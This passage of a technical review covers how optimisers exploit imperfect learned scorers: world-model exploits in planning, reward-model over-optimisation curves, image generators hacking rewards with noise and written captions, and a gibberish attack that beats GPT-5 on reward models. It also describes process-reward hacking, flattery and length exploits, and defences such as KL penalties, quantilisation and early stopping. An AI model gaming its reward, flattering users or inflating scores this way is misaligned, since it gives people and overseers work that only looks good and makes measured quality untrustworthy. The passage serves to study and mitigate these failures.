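A reversal can be too small to matter. The paper therefore also defines a looser standard, under which a reversal counts only if the two policies differ by more than ε in reality and by more than ε, the other way round, in the model. Let δ be the model's largest error about any single step, measured as the share of probability it puts on the wrong outcomes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal of this size can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

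H(ε, δ) = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

When ε is 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model whose largest error is 1 per cent is then safe up to a horizon of 11 steps. Extending the horizon to 101 steps requires a largest error of 0.01 per cent, a hundred times smaller. In the corridor example, δ is 0.05 and the safe horizon is about 5.5, which is consistent with the reversal of 3.1 at a horizon of 10.

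The formula's limit can't be lowered in general, because the corridor problem, which has the same form as an example in the proof, reaches it exactly. Most cases stay below the limit. In the paper's three-state example, with a horizon of 10 and a δ of 0.14, the limit is 5.58, but no reversals occur. In another example, with a δ of 0.64, the largest reversal is 4.35, about half the limit.

The formula is hard to apply to a model learned from pixels. It covers only environments with a finite number of states, and δ is the worst error over all states and actions. A model that is right almost everywhere but makes a fireball vanish in one position has a δ close to 1, so its safe horizon is little more than 1 + ε. For such a model, the result explains why long plans are risky but doesn't give a developer a useful limit on plan length.

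### What newer systems do differently

A common precaution is to keep imagined sequences short. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a method that starts each sequence from a real recorded state and runs it for only a few steps. Another option is to plan a few steps ahead, act, and plan again from the agent's actual state. *Dream-MPC* (2026) does this and reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. It attributes this to the short horizon and constant replanning, but the comparison covers only that task.

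Better models have also made much longer tasks possible. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and the agent trained inside this model without playing the real game. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of games, made an iron one in 29 per cent and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. It did better than a version that had only imitated the recordings, especially on the hardest steps, so what it learned inside the model carried over to the real game.

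Several design choices make this model harder to exploit than the one from 2018. It learned from recordings of people playing with a purpose instead of from random moves. The agent starts by imitating those people and is penalised for departing from their behaviour. The part that predicts the game was trained on evenly sampled recordings, because training it on clips chosen for showing success would have made its predictions too optimistic. These predictions depend directly on the agent's actions but not on its task, so the model can't learn to predict success at whatever task the agent has been given.

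Hafner and colleagues also had a person attempt 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model they tested, which tended to fill the scene with large structures that nobody had built. But items in the inventory Dreamer 4 generated were sometimes unclear or changed over time, and the model's memory covered only the previous 9.6 seconds. A policy could in principle learn to exploit such errors.

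#### The planner and the model

The search method matters here, as it did for images. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing a sequence of actions with the same world model. A sampling planner tries many sequences and keeps refining the best ones. A gradient planner calculates how to change each action to bring the predicted result closer to the goal, much as gradient ascent changes pixels. In a maze, the gradient planner's predicted distance to the goal shrank while the true distance did not. With the sampling planner, the predicted and true distances nearly matched.

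They then tried two remedies. The first was to run the gradient planner's sequences in a simulator and train the model on the actual outcomes. The second was adversarial training, where the model learns from recordings with small changes chosen to make its predictions as bad as possible. The table shows each approach's success rate, in per cent, on three of the tasks.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | With simulator corrections | With adversarial training | Sampling planner |
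|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Pushing a block into place | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Getting past a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |

Corrections helped in only one of the three tasks, even though they covered exactly the situations the planner had reached. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't solve the problem. They found that adversarial training made the predicted score change more smoothly as the actions changed, which left fewer false optima where the gradient planner could get stuck.

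Attackers can also mislead a world model by making small changes to the images it receives. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) find that the best defence is to make the network that compresses those images more robust.

Correcting the model with new experience remains a natural remedy, despite the mixed results in the table. For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber suggested letting the trained controller play the real game, adding the recordings to the data, and retraining both the model and the controller. *Rollback* (2026) applies the same idea to robots, using real movements to correct the model in the states the policy visits.

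#### Asking people what looks real

Where new experience is too expensive or dangerous to collect, people may still be able to spot the model's errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) trains a world model on people's judgements of which of two imagined sequences looks more physically realistic. In one example, an imagined agent reaches the goal of a maze in seven steps, and another reaches it in three by passing through a wall. A person asked which sequence looked more realistic would choose the first, but if asked which agent did better, they might choose the second and so reward the exploit.

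A model learned from scratch in this way needed about a million judgements to match one learned from 1,000 recorded steps, even though the judgements came from a program that knew the true rules. Repairing an existing model takes fewer judgements if the questions focus on situations where the model is uncertain. With 1,600 judgements, the share of correct predictions in mazes of 10 by 10 squares rose from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the questions were spread evenly. In mazes of 20 by 20 squares it rose from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent. These figures measure only predictive accuracy, and an agent that searches for the shortest route could still exploit a single remaining gap in a wall.

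## Text and images trained against a learned reward

A language model trained against a reward model gets its score from a network's predictions, as the Doom player did in its imagined room. In most experiments it doesn't end up writing text that looks like noise, even though it can write any string and so has far more freedom than a game player. The exceptions help to explain why this is uncommon.

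### How the training works

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The reward model is usually the same kind of network, modified to take a prompt and an answer and return a single number.

There are two common ways to raise that number. Best-of-n sampling leaves the generator unchanged: it writes n answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights instead. In one popular version, the generator writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and an answer with reward R_i gets the value

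A_i = (R_i − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Training then makes the tokens in answers with positive values more likely and the tokens in answers with negative values less likely. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their values are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6, so the fourth answer has the most influence. The next round starts from the updated generator.

Both methods can reward only answers that the generator writes. Gradient ascent on pixels instead changes the picture directly to raise the score, so it can reach pictures that no generator would have produced.

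### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold scorer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure the effect systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Others had often seen it, but measuring it requires many human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true goal. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised a generator against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

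The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao's team described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original generator and the optimised one. Taking the original generator's average gold score as 0, they found that these formulas fitted well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

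Roughly, α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly it wears off, and each method has its own values for both. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives tested predicted the later part of the curve less well.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance, so it falls more gently.

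#### The distance travelled by best-of-n

For best-of-n there is a simple formula for the KL divergence. Let u be the share of the generator's answers that score below a given answer. For one random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its density is n · u^(n−1), which is also the ratio P/Q in the definition of the KL divergence. The average of the ratio's logarithm is

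KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For the best of 1,000 answers this gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9, and for the best of 60,000 it gives 10.0. The distance grows slowly because multiplying the number of answers by sixty adds only about 4 to its logarithm.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented to show the scale). The gold score then peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of about 200 billion would erase the whole gain.

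Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, later proved that the formula gives an upper limit, though many papers had assumed it was exact. Their simplest counterexample is a generator with two equally likely answers. Always giving the better one moves the generator by only log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the n answers are unlikely to include repeats, as is usual for long answers. The figure of 5.9 is therefore an upper limit that is often close to the true value.

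Gao's team chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. It predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after all the results were in.

#### What changed the curves

As the proxies grew larger, β fell smoothly for both methods, so the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size barely beat guessing. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the results substantially, but going through the same ones four times made no difference.

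The size of the generator had little effect on over-optimisation. A generator with 6 billion parameters scored higher before optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from it. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A change to the generator can increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy score or the gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods. When Gao and his colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

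Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't alone explain the fall in the gold score, because it would only have slowed the rise, as in the earlier example of selection on a noisy measure. Gao's team attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, which occurs here as the answers move away from those the proxy was trained on.

The text remained readable. One example used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small proxy of 12 million parameters. The highest-scoring of 10 answers was a sponge, at 0.23. The highest-scoring of 1,000 was a description of a tornado, at 0.90, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, at 0.95. All three answers are in ordinary English.

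The gold scorer rated the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48, so it is also an imperfect measure of riddle quality. Because it belongs to the same family of networks as the proxies, it can't be used to detect mistakes it shares with them. The gap between proxy and true goal could be larger with human judges than these curves suggest, and people may prefer an answer that only appears to be what they wanted.

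### Later results on the same question

Researchers have since used the gold-scorer method many times. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same pattern.

Gao and his colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learned from M comparisons and the generator may move by a KL divergence of at most K, the average true gain can't exceed

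σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For K = 5.9 the first term limits the gain to 3.4 standard deviations. That is close to what a perfect judge would achieve by picking the best of 1,000 answers, which is 3.2 on average.

The second term grows extremely slowly. Doubling the gain that the data can support requires multiplying the logarithm by four, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to roughly a trillion. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

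Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The formula describes the best performance the data can support, so it levels off where the 2022 curves turn down. A generator that keeps optimising against a faulty proxy can do much worse than this limit.

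Retraining the reward model on the generator's new answers is an obvious way to keep the proxy accurate. If α and β stay the same each round, the reinforcement-learning formula implies that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds adds β · d · log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would then add 0.69 · β · d, but going from three to four would add only 0.29 · β · d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations with a gold scorer. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to flatten after three rounds.

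According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n, but it can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

### Image generators that found noise and captions

Among trained generators, the clearest case of real noise comes from Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture in 50 steps. Each step is a random draw from a normal distribution whose centre the network calculates, so a program can work out how probable that step was. The reward r arrives only when the picture is finished. The program then changes the network's weights in the direction

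Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · r(x_0, c),

averaged over many pictures. Here c is the prompt, x_t is the unfinished picture with t steps to go, and x_0 is the finished one. This makes every step that led to a high-scoring picture more likely.

Training a generator on a reward from a network that had learned from 176,000 human ratings of how attractive pictures are turned its realistic animals into artistic drawings. Another reward was higher for pictures with smaller JPEG files, and the generator learned to remove backgrounds and smooth out whatever remained. The pictures stayed recognisable, partly because Black and colleagues looked through the saved versions of each generator and showed pictures from the last one before it began to deteriorate.

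When the generator was rewarded for large JPEG files instead, it first added fine noise and sharp edges to its animals. With further training, the animals disappeared and only high-frequency noise remained.

In another experiment, the prompts asked for a specific number of animals. A model called LLaVA wrote a description of each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The generator began to write captions into its pictures instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", which LLaVA treated as evidence of six turtles.

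Both generators exploited their reward, but only LLaVA scored images incorrectly. A file format saves space by exploiting regularities, such as a patch of sky in which neighbouring pixels are alike. Noise has none, so it makes a large file. Static is therefore a correct answer if the goal is the largest possible file, just as it was the ideal input for an agent rewarded for surprise. The file-size reward failed because it left out the animal. With the turtles, the reward was for the right thing, but LLaVA misjudged whether the picture contained it.

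Noise in the output is not in itself a sign of a faulty scorer, since the accurate scorer led to noise and the faulty one led to a recognisable picture. The generator could move from a furry animal to static in small steps, because each slight increase in fine detail makes the file a little larger and so raises the reward.

The LLaVA method also worked well on other prompts. The original generator never managed "a dolphin riding a bike", but after it was trained on many combinations of animals and activities, its pictures matched such prompts much more faithfully. They also became more cartoonish, although nobody had requested that style. Black and colleagues suggest that cartoons of animals doing human things may have been common in the original training data, or that simple drawings may be easier for LLaVA to interpret.

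### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

Reward models for text give high scores to some meaningless inputs too. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well such models judge answers. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce answers that would score highly after a fixed transformation turned them from fluent text into gibberish. The language model therefore had to learn which outputs would become high-scoring gibberish. The attack needed only the scores, not access to the reward model's internal workings.

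The attacker trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and then answered 100 new prompts eight times each. GPT-5 supplied one reference answer per prompt. The table gives average rewards for two versions of the attack, which garble the text differently, and includes results from a second reward model built on a different language model.

| What the reward model scored | First reward model | Share above GPT-5 | Second reward model | Share above GPT-5 |
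|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | | 8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, first version | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |
| Gibberish, second version | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |

In the strongest case, all 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attacker produced repeated programming terms mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages. The reward model gave this 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. The average lead was 26.3, which the usual formula for turning two rewards into a preference converts to odds of more than 200 billion to one in favour of the gibberish.

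These reward models mostly give meaningless text, such as random tokens, low scores, and they rate only rare patterns within it highly. Garbling alone didn't produce those patterns. Before training, the garbled responses averaged −18.15 under the first reward model, and only about 1 per cent of them beat their reference. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues had found that a digit classifier was confident about noise without any search.

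The score also depended on length. In the second version of the attack on the first reward model, responses cut off after 1,792 tokens averaged about 7, well below GPT-5, while those that ran to the full 2,048 tokens averaged more than 30. Someone who tested the reward model only on short gibberish would have missed the problem.

#### How far the result carries over

This is strong evidence that a leading reward model gives some of its highest scores to text that nobody would want, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training would find such text. Zhang and colleagues designed their search to leave natural language, and the garbling made it do so from the first step. They also switched off the KL penalty, which developers often use to keep a generator close to its starting point.

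An ordinary generator starts from fluent answers, and the reward can't reinforce gibberish until the generator writes some. Suppose the generator gives each token of a meaningless 2,048-token string a probability of 1 in 10,000. The whole string then has a probability of about 10^−8,192, so best-of-n would in practice never find it. A generator that always wrote this string would have a KL divergence from the original of nearly 19,000, compared with at most 5.9 for choosing the best of 1,000 answers.

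Reinforcement learning can move further because each round starts where the last one ended, but it needs a path along which the score keeps rising. Random tokens and freshly garbled text score so badly that a partly garbled answer would probably score worse than a fluent one, and training would then push the generator back towards fluent text. This is inferred from the scores at a few points, because nobody in the study measured the scores along the path. With the file-size reward, the score did not dip on the way to noise.

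### Marking each step of a solution

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of more ordinary training. They studied process reward models, which developers hope will teach better reasoning by scoring each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using these scores as the only reward. Nothing in the set-up garbled the model's text.

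The first process reward model estimates, after each step, how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the score. During training, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 out of 1. The language model's solutions were elaborate and fluent, but the share of problems it solved never rose above 3 or 4 per cent.

To find out how much of this was style, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions to the following year's problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Rewording lowered the trained model's average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so 43 per cent of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395) depended on the wording. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but so few answers were correct that better reasoning can hardly explain all of it.

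Tests on ordinary solutions had not revealed this. When the researchers reworded those solutions, the scores from a larger version of the same reward model changed by only 0.02 on average. Training produced wordings that the reward model was sensitive to, but they were too unusual to matter in an ordinary test.

The second process reward model is designed to find the first mistake, and a solution gets the score of its worst step. The score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical mistake. As with the noisy pictures, the score was correct for what it measured, but a solution needs more than the absence of mistakes.

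The model's small size is another possible explanation for the low accuracy, besides the rewards. A model this small can solve very few AIME problems, so it had little chance of earning higher marks by being right. A stronger model might have gained more from real reasoning, but the experiment shows that the marks could rise almost to the maximum without such reasoning.

The researchers also attacked the same scorers by using gradients to choose up to 100 tokens to insert into wrong solutions. This raised the first scorer's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but lowered the second's from 0.66 to 0.44. Yet under ordinary training, the second scorer failed faster and more completely than the first. A scorer that holds up against one kind of search may therefore still fail against another.

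### Why most exploits stay readable

The first process reward model gives high scores to both artificial strings of tokens and fluent but bad mathematics. The search method determines which kind turns up. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the generator already shows at least occasionally.

Suppose a training run produces 500,000 answers, and one in a hundred opens with a compliment to the user. The reward model then scores about 5,000 answers with compliments. If it scores them even slightly higher for the compliment, compliments will become more common, and soon most answers will contain one. Extra paragraphs, a confident tone and headings are common enough to spread in the same way. A meaningless string with a probability of 10^−8,192 will not appear in the run, so the reward model will never score it.

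The exploits that researchers usually report involve length, flattery or persuasion. Zhang and colleagues list earlier studies in which reward models preferred overlong answers regardless of quality, or preferred flattering and persuasive answers to correct ones. Gao's team mention that in other experiments their optimised generators wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

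Training can also turn output that was rare at the start into an exploit, if each small step raises the score. This is how an image generator could get from animals to static, and text could drift similarly wherever slightly stranger wording scores slightly better. Developers may see little of this because they tend to stop a run, or go back to an earlier version, when the output begins to look odd.

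Reading a few samples exposes obvious exploits, such as a page of programming terms, but gives no protection against exploits that look good. A long, flattering answer can seem more thorough and helpful even to a careful reader, and the same reader may have trained the reward model to score it highly.

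## Limiting the search

A scorer with known errors can still be useful if the optimiser doesn't push the score too far, so developers often leave the scorer as it is and restrain the optimiser. They then need another guide to where the search should stay, usually a record or model of what is normal, and they have to accept a lower score than the optimiser could reach.

### Sampling and maximising

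A computer that has learned from photographs of faces can produce a new picture in two ways. A generator learns how common different pictures are and draws new ones with roughly the same frequencies, so it draws mostly ordinary faces. A search looks for the picture that a face scorer rates highest. It ignores how common a picture is, so a single patch of static that rates slightly higher than every real face will win. (People disagree about how much one can infer from realistic generated faces about agents that maximise.)

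The two methods differ even if the score is the probability itself. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. In practice, the tosses will produce a sequence with about 600 heads, because there are vastly more such sequences, even though each one is less probable than all heads.

One formula covers both methods and everything between them:

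p_λ(x) = p₀(x) · exp( λ · r(x) ) / Z.

Here p₀(x) is the prior (the generator's own probability of drawing picture x), r(x) is the score, λ is the weight on the score, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A weight of 0 gives plain sampling from the generator. As the weight grows, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring pictures that the generator could draw at all.

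Suppose a generator draws ordinary faces 99 per cent of the time, striking portraits 1 per cent of the time, and a certain kind of static with a probability of 1 in 10^40. The scorer gives these pictures 5, 7 and 20 points respectively. The table shows the percentage of pictures of each kind.

| Weight λ | Ordinary faces | Striking portraits | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | practically 0 |
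| 1 | 93 | 7 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | practically 0 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 99.9 | 0.007 |
| 7 | 0.0002 | 3 | 97 |
| 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 100 |

Raising the weight improves the pictures up to a point, beyond which static quickly replaces them. Testing a weight of 5 would give little warning of this, since only about one picture in six billion would be static.

Weak optimisation can also be slow. Black and colleagues tried universal guidance, which leaves the generator unchanged and uses the scorer's gradients to adjust each picture during generation. For the prompt "wolf", it raised the average predicted attractiveness from 5.95 to 6.14, compared with 6.63 for reinforcement learning. Each guided picture took almost two minutes, while the retrained generator took four seconds per picture.

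### The KL penalty

The KL penalty described earlier leads to the same formula. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy. Let π* be the distribution given by the formula above, with π₀ as the prior and 1/β as the weight. Writing out the logarithms shows that the objective equals

β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never above 0 and equals 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. In the faces example, always drawing static has a KL divergence of about 92. Static becomes the better choice once β falls below about 0.15, which corresponds to a weight of about 6.7.

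Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out that a language model can't practically sample from π* exactly, because choosing each token would require a sum over every possible continuation. Reinforcement learning and soft best-of-n both approximate it. Soft best-of-n picks answer i out of n with a probability proportional to exp(λ · r_i), so the choice is nearly random when λ is low and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ rises. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing a random number of answers, based on a Poisson distribution, and keeping the best. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of this method is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average score.

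The penalty discourages giving any rare answer often, even a good one such as a brilliant proof. An agent can also end up somewhere new after changing its actions very little, as when a driver makes one unusual turn of the wheel near a cliff. Laidlaw's team therefore compares how often the old and new policies visit each state. Kwa and colleagues cite this work but show that this version of the penalty has the same weakness, described next.

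#### Unlimited reward for little divergence

KL divergence is an average over everything a policy does, so a policy can do something extraordinary and still have a small divergence if it does it rarely enough. Suppose the proxy reward of the starting policy's answers exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1, which gives an average of 2. A new policy usually behaves like the starting one, but a small fraction of the time it gives an answer whose reward is above some very high threshold.

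| Threshold | Share of answers above it | Average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | about 200 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | about 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | about 20,000 | 0.0027 |

The average reward grows without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the true value of each answer lies between 0 and 1, the last policy can change the average true value by at most about 0.0001.

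Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem requires the proxy reward to be heavy-tailed under the starting policy, with a finite average. For policies that act over several steps, it also requires that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the reward depends only on the final state. Language models meet these two conditions, because each action adds a token and the reward depends on the finished text. The theorem doesn't require error and true value to be independent. If the true value is light-tailed, its average approaches its average under the starting policy as the divergence approaches zero.

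The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β is more likely to increase both reward and divergence, which might still improve the true value. They are more worried about training with a cap on the divergence. A policy near the cap can raise its reward by making a rare exploit more extreme, and stay within the cap by exploiting less often or giving up quality elsewhere. Once the reward is large, the lost quality matters less.

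Kwa and colleagues state that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. This is right for normally distributed errors, where the average true value under π* is 1/β if the true value is also normal with a standard deviation of 1. But with the exponential error from the earlier table, the best achievable objective becomes infinite once β falls to 1, so the average true value under π* never exceeds 1. The claim therefore requires errors with thinner tails than the exponential distribution has.

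Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the reward models they examined. They also used gradients to search one of these models for token strings with extreme rewards. The best string scored 2.24, but its probability under the language model was about exp(−1,340). Using it in 1 per cent of answers would add 13.4 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the average reward. The same divergence would allow a policy to produce only the highest-scoring one in 600,000 of its ordinary answers. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 by 26 points would also add little to the average reward for its divergence if it were as improbable as the meaningless string in the earlier example. Neither result rules out a string that is more probable and scores far higher.

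### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule that limits every action separately. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as choosing at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution D, ranked by the proxy. If D describes how often people take each action, the agent imitates people when q equals 1, and as q approaches 0 it comes closer to maximising the proxy among the actions that people might take.

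The agent can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as D does. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is never negative. It follows that

E_Q[ c(a) ] ≤ E_D[ c(a) ] / q,

where Q is the agent's distribution. If q is 0.01 and the expected cost under D is 0.0001, the agent's expected cost is at most 0.01.

For example, if a disaster counts as 1 unit of harm and everything else as 0, people cause one disaster in 10,000 actions and the agent causes at most one in 100. It reaches that rate only if every disaster ranks in the top 1 per cent. If disasters are unrelated to the ranking, the rate stays at one in 10,000. A maximiser has no such limit and would cause a disaster every time if one ranked first.

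A KL limit gives much weaker protection. The agent with a q of 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. Another policy with the same divergence could cause the disaster 57 per cent of the time.

#### What the trusted distribution has to supply

The bound depends on how rare harmful actions are under D. If people often do something harmful, the agent may do it up to 1/q times as often. If D is a faulty model of people that makes harmful actions ten times too common, the limit is also ten times looser. In MIRI's example, an agent meant to reduce cancer could do so by causing more deaths from another illness. The agent is unlikely to choose this plan if D gives it a very low probability, which depends on how the designers build D.

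Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what else the guarantee needs. He writes the true value as the proxy plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k in the human demonstrations. If the hidden part is never positive, the agent's expected true value is at least

E_Q[ proxy ] − k/q,

and no other strategy has a better guarantee. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the possible hidden loss by 90 · k, so it improves the guarantee only if the average proxy score rises by more than that.

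If hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden gain of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden loss of 1,000. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But if the actions with hidden losses rank higher on the proxy, an agent that picks from the top half loses 1,000 every time. When losses have a limit but gains don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, depending on the numbers.

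Maximising the proxy plus a bonus for actions that people often take doesn't give the same protection, as Carey's blog post *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains. The protection comes from sampling, as with the coin, but this agent still settles on one action, and all the hidden harm might be in that action.

MIRI also notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that picks from the top tenth at each of six steps can make a particular sequence of six actions a million times as likely as it was in the original distribution. Ranking whole sequences avoids this, but the agent then has far more possibilities to consider. Quantilising also limits what an agent can achieve. The agent can't reliably carry out a plan that people would come up with once in a billion tries unless q is about one in a billion, and the bound then gives almost no protection.

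Carey tested the idea in three games. A maximiser rewarded for being far to the right kept its car on a hill instead of driving to the finish. Another, rewarded for leaning forward, made a one-legged robot fall over. A third scored well at pinball by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey had decided to count as cheating. The quantilisers, which learned by imitating the human games with the best proxy scores, did better than the maximisers in all three games.

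Imitating all the human games was harder to beat. The strictest quantiliser, with a q of 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation with the robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than it in the other two games. One of these was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The agents had limited recordings to learn from, and a q of 0.01 corresponds to about four of the 380 pinball games. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in 2024, calls the method more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

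### Stopping early

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. Its ratio of new to old probability, given earlier as n · u^(n−1), is never more than n, so picking the best of 100 answers makes no answer more than 100 times as common. This limit is valuable against a dangerous answer that the generator gives once in a million tries. It does nothing about ordinary mistakes, because if 30 per cent of the generator's answers are wrong, a hundredfold increase would allow every selected answer to be wrong. Developers therefore also need to decide when more selection stops helping.

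HedgeTune, a program by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to estimate the n, or the λ in soft best-of-n, at which the average true score peaks. Running it takes little computing time, but somebody has to supply the true scores.

The method relies on a theorem that the true score either moves steadily in one direction as selection grows stronger or turns exactly once. If it turns only once, a program can find the peak easily. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any true score that is bounded and never negative, which is too broad. Let u again be the share of answers that the proxy ranks lower, and suppose the true score is

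u − u^10 + u^100 / 2.

The average true score of best-of-n is then 0.41 for n = 1, 0.53 for n = 3, 0.31 for n = 50 and 0.46 for n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice as n grows. The theorem's conclusion holds if the true score, as a function of u, changes direction at most once. That is plausible for many reward models, but a developer would have to check it.

Without true scores, people often decide by eye when to stop training. Black and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no general method for preventing over-optimisation existed, and cited evidence from Gao's team that a KL penalty might work no better than stopping early. Black's team trained an image generator on four prompts with one learned reward and checked it with a second. Within 25,000 reward calculations, the second score began to fall for "four wolves in the park". At 20,000, the pictures were still good, and the generator had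 outscored published results from a rival method that used a KL penalty. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. It does suggest that a stopping point chosen for one prompt may be too late for another.

### Penalties for leaving the data

In an offline design problem, an engineer has records of past designs and how well they worked, but can't test new ones during the search. The engineer fits a scorer to the records and searches for a design with a high score. One conservative method subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as a design becomes less like the recorded ones. Another trains the scorer to give lower scores to designs that a search finds outside the records.

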